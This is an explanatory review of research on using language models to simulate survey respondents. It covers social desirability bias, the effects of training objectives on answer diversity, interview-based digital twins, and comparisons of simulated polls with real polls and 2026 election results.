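Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer in ways that others will view favourably. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the usual test, a list of statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Hardly anyone is always willing to do so, so a person who agrees with many such statements is probably giving a flattering picture of themselves. The test works because the approved answer is rarely the true one. Opinion surveys seldom separate approved answers from true ones so clearly, and researchers have tried several methods to deal with this problem.

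Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found this problem by accident. They ran 14 psychology studies on an early GPT-3.5 model, with about 1,000 runs each at a temperature of 1. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because the model gave the same answer to a key question in virtually every run. They call this the "correct answer" effect and apply the term when at least 99 per cent of runs give the same answer. The table compares some of these answers with those of several thousand people.

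| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| I would rather kiss a film star than receive $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| I would go to a distant shop for a discount on the more expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
| I am politically conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |

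The definition requires only that the answers be uniform, so it doesn't distinguish an approved answer from a common one. The model exaggerated the majority's view of the trolley case, but on the shopping question it always gave the minority's answer. Another version of that question offered the same total saving, but with the discount on the cheaper item. People were less willing to travel when the discount was on the expensive item, while the model always chose to travel. It may have treated the question as a problem in consistent reasoning.

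The model chose whichever end of the political scale came last, strongly conservative with one order and strongly liberal with the other, so its answer wasn't a stable preference. Of the nine uniform answers, three did not hold when the options were reversed. The trolley answer did, and the model also gave it in all 982 runs with random demographic profiles added.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. When the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially approved end on all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. On a five-point scale, its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. A preference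 for common answers does not easily explain this shift, because it should affect an item equally whether the item appears alone or with others.

The likely reason is that several items together reveal what the test is about. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, even when the prompt contained only one question. The shift therefore can't come only from the model keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones.

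A habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain the shift either. When the researchers reworded all the items so that agreement lowered scores on approved traits, the shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations but kept its direction. Larger and newer models tended to shift more. Going from 1 to 10 items per prompt moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

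When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, most of its average scores were close to the neutral midpoint. The experiment therefore shows that a model moves towards approved answers when the setting suggests an evaluation, but it does not show that the model's answers end up further from people's. The experiment also used no identity prompts.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared simulated Americans' answers to ten ANES questions with those of real Americans. They labelled each answer option desirable, undesirable or safe. On government help with the cost of health insurance, for instance, more spending is the desirable answer, less is undesirable and no change is safe. They then measured whether the simulated answers leaned further towards the desirable side than the real ones did. They counted a new prompt as an improvement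 only if it reduced any such lean and brought the whole distribution of answers closer to the real one.

This method can show whether a model errs towards approved answers or away from them. It doesn't fully separate approval from popularity, because on some questions most people choose the desirable option, and a model that exaggerates the majority will err in the same direction. It also doesn't fully separate approval from left-wing politics. On every question where the researchers could identify a desirable side, that side was also the more left-wing one, although left and right differed only weakly on drug addiction and gender roles.

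Chapala and colleagues tried several prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Instructions to think analytically or answer sincerely had no consistent benefit. Rewording the questions in neutral language and in the third person helped two of the three models, but most of the average gains depended on which questions were asked. Asking what "this respondent" would think was the most reliable change, and it reduced the lean in the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1 mini. This may work because the model no longer appears to be judged, but the new wording also asks for a prediction about someone else, which could itself help.

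Some of the worst results in *SimBench* also concern views that people disapprove of. Hu and colleagues found that on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories, even the best models often did worse than a guess that every answer was equally common. They suggest that safety training makes such views harder to simulate. This doesn't obviously explain why the models did just as badly on ratings of jokes, or why GPT-4.1 predicted answers to a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes unusually well, scoring 61.9 out of 100.

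In the Eurobarometer study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, all four models underestimated Europeans' support for workplace uses of AI, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale. The questions covered uses such as monitoring workers and dismissing them automatically. Disapproval may be the safer answer to such questions, which could explain the gap, but the study did not test this.

### What likelihood training rewards

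Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame flattening on the way developers train models to predict text. In their view, the standard training loss, called cross-entropy, rewards a model for producing the more likely text and so discourages a range of answers. But the mathematics of the loss doesn't support this. If $p_k$ is the share of training texts that continue with answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it, the expected loss is

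$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 q_k=H(p)+KL(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the exact mix of answers in the text.

Cross-entropy loss by itself penalises a model for ignoring the minority answer. If 60 per cent of texts continue with "yes" and 40 per cent with "no", a model that predicts those proportions has an average loss of 0.97 bits. If it predicts 90 and 10 instead, the average rises to 1.42 bits, because the loss is large each time the text continues with "no". If it gives "no" zero probability, the loss is infinite.

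Likelihood training can still flatten opinion indirectly, because $p$ describes texts, not people. If supporters of a proposal write nine tenths of the comments about it, a perfectly trained model will reproduce a 90/10 split even if the public is evenly divided. Developers use the same loss to fine-tune a base model on example answers. If those answers all take the same careful position, the model minimizes its loss by taking it too. This may be why OLMo's answers in *The One-Word Census* had already become more conventional after this fine-tuning.

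The experiment by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson can't separate these causes because it included no base model. One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna, was trained on data without moralising answers, and it also gave flattened answers. Flattening therefore doesn't require refusals and moral lectures in the training data, but Wizard Vicuna had still been trained on example answers. The researchers attribute the extra uniformity of the GPT models to post-training.

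### How reward training favours one answer

Reward training has a different goal. Developers usually want answers with a high reward that don't stray too far from those of the starting model, often called the reference model. If $p_k$ is now the reference model's probability for answer $k$ and $r_k$ is the reward, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_k q_k r_k-\beta\,KL(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the divergence uses natural logarithms. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the quantity

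$$r_k-\beta\left(\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}+1\right)$$

must be the same for every answer. Solving for $q_k$ gives the formula from Dierking and colleagues, except that $\beta$ here is the inverse of theirs:

$$q_k\propto p_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.25$, a reward difference of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded one by $e^4$, or about 55, so an even split becomes about 98/2.

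The reward difference in this example doesn't require the raters to agree. Developers often train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

A difference of 1 means that raters choose the first answer 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta=1$, training would turn the even split into 73/27, matching the raters' choices. With $\beta=0.25$, the split would become 98/2, although raters chose the second answer 27 per cent of the time.

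Under the same formula, an approved answer can also displace a more common one. If the reference model gives the approved answer 30 per cent of the time, the same reward raises that to 96 per cent. Reward training favours the majority's opinion only where the raters prefer it, or where the rewards are equal and that opinion already leads. These figures are for an idealised optimum, which real training may not reach. People who rate a chatbot's replies are also rarely choosing between survey answers.

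### Base and post-trained models compared

If reward training narrows the range of answers, post-trained models should do relatively badly on questions that divide people. *SimBench* largely confirms this, since the benefit of post-training shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose (a correlation of −0.94). Hu and colleagues also estimated that post-training directly added 6.46 points to the 100-point score, probably because the models followed instructions better, but subtracted 1.74 points by making their answers less varied.

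Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Pre-training minimises $KL(p\,\|\,q)$, which penalises a model for missing any answer that occurs in the text. Reward training in effect minimises $KL(q\,\|\,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the optimum derived above, and this can concentrate a model's output on one of several good answers. But if the model can match $\sigma$ exactly, minimising either direction of the divergence from $\sigma$ gives $\sigma$. In the two-answer example, the concentration comes from the rewards and the small $\beta$, which already make $\sigma$ a 98/2 split.

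Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from letter probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so differences between the two groups could come from the method as well as the training. Asking the post-trained models for single answers would probably have made the loss of variety look worse.

The scoring also favours models that spread their answers evenly on divided questions. Suppose a model always gives each option an equal share, and the total variation distance between its answers and the human answers averages 0.3 across a dataset. It would score 67 on a divided question where the distance is 0.1, and −67 on a question with broad agreement where the distance is 0.5. Some of the base models' advantage on divided questions may therefore come from giving even answers to everything, as they did in the census test by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and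 not from knowing how people disagree.

Base models don't do well overall. The best one in *SimBench*, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, compared with 40.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the base version of Gemma 3 4B did slightly worse than giving every answer an equal share. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, the post-trained version usually beat its base model. In the interviews that Grief-Albert and colleagues simulated, base models did much better than post-trained ones but hardly better than equal shares. A base model can therefore vary its answers and still predict poorly who gives which one.

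The type of post-training also matters. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 in *SimBench*, better than its base model, and kept the base model's ability to handle questions that divide people. The ordinary post-trained version of that base model scored 16.6, but its gains were mainly on questions where people agree. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve disagreement if the training examples contain it, though general post-training has so far improved the overall score more.

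### Whose answers the reward models prefer

If rewards push models towards approved answers, the scores that reward models give should show which answers those are. Elle tested seven open reward models, which score possible answers to a question rather than write their own. Elle had them score every option for 493 OpinionQA questions, converted the scores into percentages with the formula that Santurkar and colleagues had used for log probabilities, and compared the results with the real answers of 60 groups.

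Some reward models matched people more closely than others, but the order of groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were also close to people with incomes below $30,000. They were further from some religious groups and from people with strong political views. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward training gives models the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans, although Santurkar and colleagues found that several tuned models resembled those Americans.

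The ranking may reflect the method more than the reward models' opinions. When the rewards for different answers are close, the formula gives nearly equal percentages. As with letter probabilities, these percentages best match groups whose opinions are evenly divided, including people with low incomes and moderate views.

Small differences in reward can have a large effect in training. If the rewards for two answers differ by 0.5, Elle's conversion gives the answers 62 and 38 per cent, while training from an even split with $\beta=0.25$ would give them 88 and 12. The formula for the optimum depends on the size of the differences as well as the ranking of the answers, although Elle argues that only the ranking matters for training.

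The seven reward models also differed on stereotypes. In a test with ambiguous stories, some scored the stereotyped answer higher and others scored "unknown" higher, so there was no single approved answer that all seven favoured.

Elle found that identity prompts barely changed the rewards. When Elle added descriptions of people in the three forms that Santurkar and colleagues had used, most reward models matched the described group no better than before. If the reward is the same whoever is supposed to be speaking, training pushes every simulated person towards the same answer. Suppose 80 per cent of the tenants and 40 per cent of the homeowners simulated by a reference model support a rent cap. If "yes" has a reward 1 higher than "no" for both groups and $\beta$ is 0.25, training raises support to 99.5 and 97 per cent. The 40-point gap shrinks to about 2 points, and nearly all the disagreement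 within each group disappears.

That can't be the whole explanation, because current models often exaggerate the differences between groups. This might happen if raters reward answers that fit the person described in the prompt. If "yes" has the higher reward for tenants and "no" for homeowners, support becomes 99.5 per cent among tenants and 1 per cent among homeowners, and the gap grows to 98 points. The same training could then erase differences on one question and exaggerate them on another. Elle's results provide little evidence of such rewards, but they come from open reward models tested mostly in 2024. The reward models behind current assistants may respond more strongly to the person in the prompt.

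## Longer personal profiles and tests against new polls

Reward training may push simulated people towards the same answers, but the prompts could also contribute. A profile that gives only an age, a party and an income leaves out almost everything else about a person, so researchers have tried much longer profiles. Some contain a person's interview responses or answers to earlier surveys, while others contain details invented by a language model or chosen at random.

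### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much better a model can answer for someone when it has a long interview with that person. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked a fixed set of questions and added its own follow-ups. The questions ranged from the person's life story to experiences of arrest. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

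The participants then filled in the core of the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they did all of this again, which showed how often they gave the same answers.

The model answered 150 General Social Survey questions as each participant, using one of five descriptions of that person. The descriptions left out the participant's own answers to those questions. The researchers also removed test questions that overlapped too much with the interview or other survey questions.

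| Source of the answer | Share matching the person's real answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Model with demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

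Given only demographic traits, one of the strongest current models did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. That guess scores 20.2 points below people's own consistency. Demographic traits closed 5 per cent of this gap, and the interview and survey answers together closed 67 per cent. A large part of the failure to predict individuals is therefore due to a lack of information about each person.

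Some studies divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people answer the same questions, which makes results look better than they are. On that scale, the best simulation scores 92 per cent, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75 per cent.

Longer profiles also made the simulated sample as a whole more realistic. Park and colleagues measured eight known faults, such as wrong averages and too little spread, and calculated how much of each fault the longer profile removed:

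$$\text{gap closed}=1-\frac{|d_{\text{long}}|}{|d_{\text{demographic}}|}$$

Here $d$ is how far a statistic for the simulated sample is from its value for the real participants. With the interview and survey answers, the model closed 50 per cent of the gap in averages, 57 per cent of the gap in spread and 60 per cent of the gap in how strongly answers to different questions correlate. Between 40 and 50 per cent of each gap therefore remained, even though the model was given two hours of conversation with each person it represented.

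The eighth fault did not improve. In the economic games, simulated players came closer than real people to the choices that would earn the most money, whatever the profile contained. The average error was 0.27 with demographic traits and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. This may be because someone's account of their life and opinions contains little about how they would divide money with a stranger.

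A conventional statistical model, using decision trees fitted to other participants' answers, matched 72.6 per cent of survey responses, about as many as Claude. If a pollster has already asked a thousand people a question, they can fill in the missing answers without a language model. Claude's advantage is that it made its predictions without any participant's answer to the target question.

The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on other participants' answers. It reached 75.2 per cent with the long profile of interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2 per cent with demographic traits. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 69.0 per cent with the long profile, so adding information about the person improved the result more than fine-tuning did. The researchers had registered their main analyses in advance, but added the survey-based profiles, the fine-tuned models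 and the measures of distortion later.

### Digital twins and questions they have not seen

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit from long profiles. They used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions, in an average of 145 minutes. Each digital twin received all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text. Most of the questions were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, prices, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and well-known experiments on biased thinking.

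The researchers then invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare each twin's answers with those of the person it simulated. They calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

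| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation between twins and people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic traits, which was not statistically significant. They raised the correlation more, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. But the correlation was only 0.197, which means the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

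The twins' averages weren't very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues estimate that a random sample of about ten people would give an equally precise average.

The paper describes five distortions. The twins differ too little from one another, and they answer more like a stereotype of their person's demographic group than like the person. They represent some groups better than others. They also have ideological leanings and behave more rationally than people do. All five had already appeared in studies with much shorter profiles, so using 500 answers per person did not remove any of them.

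The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, partly because the studies calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the interview study correlated each person's answers with the simulation's answers across questions. Suppose nearly everyone gives free parks a 5, higher taxes a 3 and littering a 1. A model that answers 5, 3 and 1 for everybody will correlate almost perfectly with each person's answers, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. Peng and colleagues instead correlated real and simulated answers across people, one question at a time, which gives such a model no credit.

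That does not explain the accuracy results, where the interviews added 9 points to demographic traits and the 500 answers added almost nothing. The two studies score accuracy differently, but the content of the profiles probably matters too. The interviews covered politics, family and work, which the General Social Survey also asks about. The 500 answers included a personality test and reasoning puzzles, which have less to do with what someone thinks of hiring algorithms. If this is right, a long profile helps only when it contains opinions or experiences related to the new question.

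Investors have backed the more optimistic view. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a company that grew out of the interview study, has raised $100 million. They also made the failed twins' data public so that others can try to improve on the twins.

### Shopping baskets and film reviews

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the source of a profile matters. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a person's film reviews, online purchases or survey answers, and the model wrote a short description of the person and guessed their demographic traits. To simulate a group such as women or people aged 30 to 49, the researchers took the 30 descriptions that the model had matched to the group most confidently. The model then gave percentages for each description, and the researchers averaged them.

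The comparison was a prompt that gave a single trait, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, this prompt had an average total variation distance of 0.151 from the groups' real answers. Descriptions based on purchases scored 0.163, and those based on film reviews scored 0.169, the same as a prompt with no description. Descriptions based on other surveys scored between 0.167 and 0.192. On two of the five surveys tested, some of these descriptions came closer to the real answers than the single trait did, though on one of those two the single trait did worse than no description.

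Wrong guesses about demographics caused part of the problem, such as when a description based on a woman's purchases might represent men. When the researchers used people's real traits to assign descriptions to groups, the distance for one of the outside surveys fell from 0.184 to 0.159. That is a clear improvement, but naming one trait still worked better.

Descriptions based on answers from the same survey worked better. The researchers split the General Social Survey, wrote descriptions from 80 per cent of its questions and people's real demographics, and predicted answers to the other 20 per cent. In three splits, the distance was 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single trait. The distance fell by about a tenth on average, and fell most for the groups with the fewest respondents.

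These results fit the earlier finding by Fröhling and colleagues that the most useful items in a profile are the ones that correlate with the target question. They are a problem for anyone who hopes to use data that companies already hold, because a shopping history is detailed but contains little about opinions. The useful profiles come from people who have already answered most of the survey. Lee and colleagues used a model from early 2025 for the main results, and a stronger one might infer more from a list of purchases.

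### Letting a model invent the details

Asking a model to write a life story for each simulated person is much cheaper than interviewing anyone. But the story can't contain new facts about a real respondent. Let $X$ be the person's profile, $S$ the story that the model writes from the profile, and $Y$ the person's real answer. Then

$$I(Y;S\mid X)=0$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that the story adds about the answer for someone who already knows the profile. The model made up everything in $S$ that isn't in $X$. A story may still help by making the simulated people more varied, or by prompting the model to use knowledge it would otherwise ignore. It can also do harm if the model tends to invent the same sort of person again and again.

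Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated US presidential elections with profiles that contained different amounts of model-written detail. As the model wrote more of the profile, the results moved to the left, and with the most detailed profiles the Democrats won every state. If a model tends to write characters who love nature and volunteer, and then uses those details to predict how they vote, a small bias in the profiles can produce a large shift in the simulated results.

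Lee and colleagues also tried descriptions that Claude wrote from its own knowledge of a group, without any behavioural record. On four of the five surveys, these descriptions did worse than naming a single trait.

The method that Bang, Kim and Min developed also adds made-up details, namely a level of interest in politics and departures from the party line, but a random number generator chooses them. A quarter of the people have a high level of interest, 35 per cent a middle level and 40 per cent a low one. For each issue, the program draws a number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and compares it with a threshold that depends on the level of interest, $k$:

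$$|z|<0.4k:\ \text{same as the party},\qquad |z|>1.2k:\ \text{noticeably different}$$

Anything between the two limits counts as somewhat different, and the sign of $z$ determines whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than others in the party. For people with a middle level of interest, $k$ is 1.6, so they agree with their party on about 48 per cent of issues. For those with a low level, $k$ is 0.6, so they agree on 19 per cent and differ noticeably on 47 per cent. Highly interested people always follow the party line. The program also randomly assigns how important each person finds six values, such as tradition and security.

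One resulting profile describes a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate change and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. The draws are equally likely to fall on either side of the party's typical position, so they do not push the whole sample to the left or right, as details invented by a model can.

The content of these details matters, not just the profile's length. When the researchers replaced them with random hobbies and daily routines, the error in the correlations between questions rose from 1.68 to 2.10 for the open model Qwen3.8 27B. When asked again, the simulated people moved to the other side of the scale in 7.4 per cent of cases, about as often as real people surveyed ten days apart (8.1 per cent).

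The method did less well at predicting how people react to news. In a real experiment, short news items about subjects such as crime shifted opinions on spending in those areas by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. In Qwen, the opinions of simulated people with ordinary profiles shifted by 0.64, and those of simulated people with the added details by 0.39 to 0.48. A campaign that tested its messages on the more detailed profiles would still expect an effect several times too large.

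The invented departures also apply only to issues that the profile names, so the researcher must know the survey's subjects in advance. Because the departures are random, they do not reflect any real person's views. The method is meant to reproduce how opinions combine across a population, which is a more modest aim than building digital twins.

### How published polls get into a test

As with stated percentages, a model's training data may already include the results it is supposed to predict, which researchers call leakage. Testing on a new poll doesn't fully solve the problem. If the president's approval has moved by only one point since the last poll, a model that repeats the old figure will still look accurate. A fair test of a familiar question therefore needs the previous poll as a baseline. A new question is a harder test because the model has no earlier figure to repeat, although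 its training data may include results for similar questions.

Leakage helps mainly with totals, as Chen and colleagues note, and much less with individuals. Park and colleagues tested how well someone could predict participants' answers by knowing only the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey. Choosing that survey's most common answer to each of the 132 shared questions matched 56.3 per cent of participants' answers. The simulation reached 72.8 per cent with interviews and survey answers. Memory of published totals can't explain that result, because a model can't use totals to work out which participants disagree with the majority.

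Companies that sell simulated respondents often report accuracy against published surveys. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins on core subjects such as shopping, sport and health, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical opt-in online panels. The benchmarks came from Pew, Gallup and others. A model could have learned some of these figures in training, but even with that possible advantage, only 19 of the more than 40 surveys the company tested had an average error below 5 points.

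### Familiar questions and new ones

In 2026, Pew Research Center tested whether AI-generated answers can duplicate a high-quality poll. It built digital twins from profile information and compared their answers with those of human respondents. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. Errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

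Smith also reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when the public was more divided. Both faults also occur with short identity prompts. The experiment included topical questions and tests of factual knowledge, and compared different AI models.

Pew has a long-standing commitment to interviewing people, and its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, said in a Pew Research Center interview that it does not use AI to find out what the public thinks. Pew therefore had less reason than a vendor to hope that the twins would succeed, but it also has a large panel of carefully recruited people to compare them with, which most vendors lack.

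The polling company Verasight has run the longest series of such tests. It sells access to a panel of human respondents, so simulated respondents would compete with its main product. That is a reason to read its conclusions with some care, though it publishes its figures and has tried to improve the simulations as well as criticise them.

In the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 US adults. On approval of Donald Trump and voting intentions for Congress, the average error ranged from 4 points with the best model to 23 with the worst. The error for the main demographic groups averaged about 8 points. FlowingData, a site about data and statistics, quotes errors of up to 15 points on disapproval of Trump among groups such as Black respondents, and 30 points in one very small group. The models almost never answered "don't know", while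 about 3 per cent of people did.

The figure of 30 points needs some caution. If a group has 15 members in the human sample and is evenly split, the standard error of the human figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{15}}\approx0.13$$

or 13 points. Part of a 30-point difference in such a group could come from the people and not the model. The errors of 8 points in larger groups are harder to dismiss.

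Later tests showed that accuracy depends heavily on whether a question is familiar. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* again cites an error of about 4 points on Trump's approval but found that models did badly on subjects that pollsters ask about less often. Switching to GPT-5 and giving the model more data did not reliably help, and one estimate on immigration was off by 11.3 points.

In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 adults. It also had a model answer for the same people based on their demographic traits. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) found that the simulation failed on both political and non-political questions, and that its accuracy depended on the type of question as well as the subject. On some questions, the model did not choose answer options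 that a noticeable number of people had chosen. This is a stronger test than reproducing old polls because outsiders wrote the questions and nobody had published the answers.

Verasight then built the best simulation it could. According to its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, errors fell to about 2 points on familiar political questions but still reached 12.8 points on newer ones. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely helped, as expected from Hou and Wang's formula. Verasight concludes that such results are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

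That description seems right as a matter of method, whatever the company's interests. 

A poll can detect an unexpected change in opinion, while a language model can predict the change only if something in its training or prompt points to it.

A more favourable result comes from Electric Twin, a company that sells a simulated audience. According to the trade site CMOtech UK, a study compared its product with samples from several online survey platforms, using the same recruitment targets and weighting for all. A separate polling firm, Stack Data Strategy, collected the human answers. On most questions, the simulated result fell within the range of the human results.

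But the human samples' figures for voting intention were up to 20 points apart, and a simulation can easily fall within a range that wide. By this standard, worse human samples make the simulation look better. The study is still a useful reminder that a single online poll can be wrong, and that a difference of a few points between a simulation and one human sample may be partly due to error in the sample.

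### The 2026 elections

An election avoids that problem, because the result is a count of votes and researchers can record their predictions before there is a result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test on 14 competitive races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 profiles from a detailed table of the population, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's national figures for party membership. GPT-6 Sol then gave the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. The researchers recorded the final predictions five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

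| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners named correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

These are errors in the margin between the two main candidates. Moving one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. That is close to the best model's error on familiar questions in Verasight's first test.

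Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its lean. The squared error splits into a part that all the races share and a part that varies between them:

$$\text{RMSE}^2=\text{lean}^2+s^2$$

Solving for $s$ gives 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, so without the shared lean the two would have been fairly close. But nobody knew the size of the lean before the election, and 14 races on the same day are too few to be sure how the methods would rank next time. The researchers had also built the 2024 result into the simulation's profiles, so the simulation relied partly on real votes.

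The simulated voters mostly showed the right direction for differences between demographic groups, with a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll, but they understated the size of those differences, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated it. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, who are often the people a campaign most wants to understand. A party label or past vote is of little use to a model in predicting their opinions.

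An academic test of the same year's House elections missed in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated voters invented biographies and memories of major events, and gave some of them recent news. It then took the simulated voters through the steps psychologists think people follow when they answer a survey question. A statistical model turned the answers into national and district estimates, weighting each type of voter by its share of the population.

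The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Profiles with demographics alone had produced a result less favourable to the Democrats than the polls, so the added detail turned an underestimate into a large overestimate. Simulated voters who formed a judgement from the news favoured the Democrats more than those who only recalled an existing opinion, though this difference was very uncertain.

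Jonaitis and colleagues compare their simulation's figure with polls, not the final result. The Senate polls in Verasight's test had underestimated the Democrats, and if the House polls did too, the simulation's real error was smaller than 10 points. The researchers also ran the simulation for only one week of the campaign and could not separate the effects of the biographies, the memories and the news.

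The two simulations of the 2026 elections leaned in opposite directions, so no single correction would work for both. Subtracting a few points from the Democrats, as the older results with invented life stories might suggest, would have made Verasight's Senate predictions worse.
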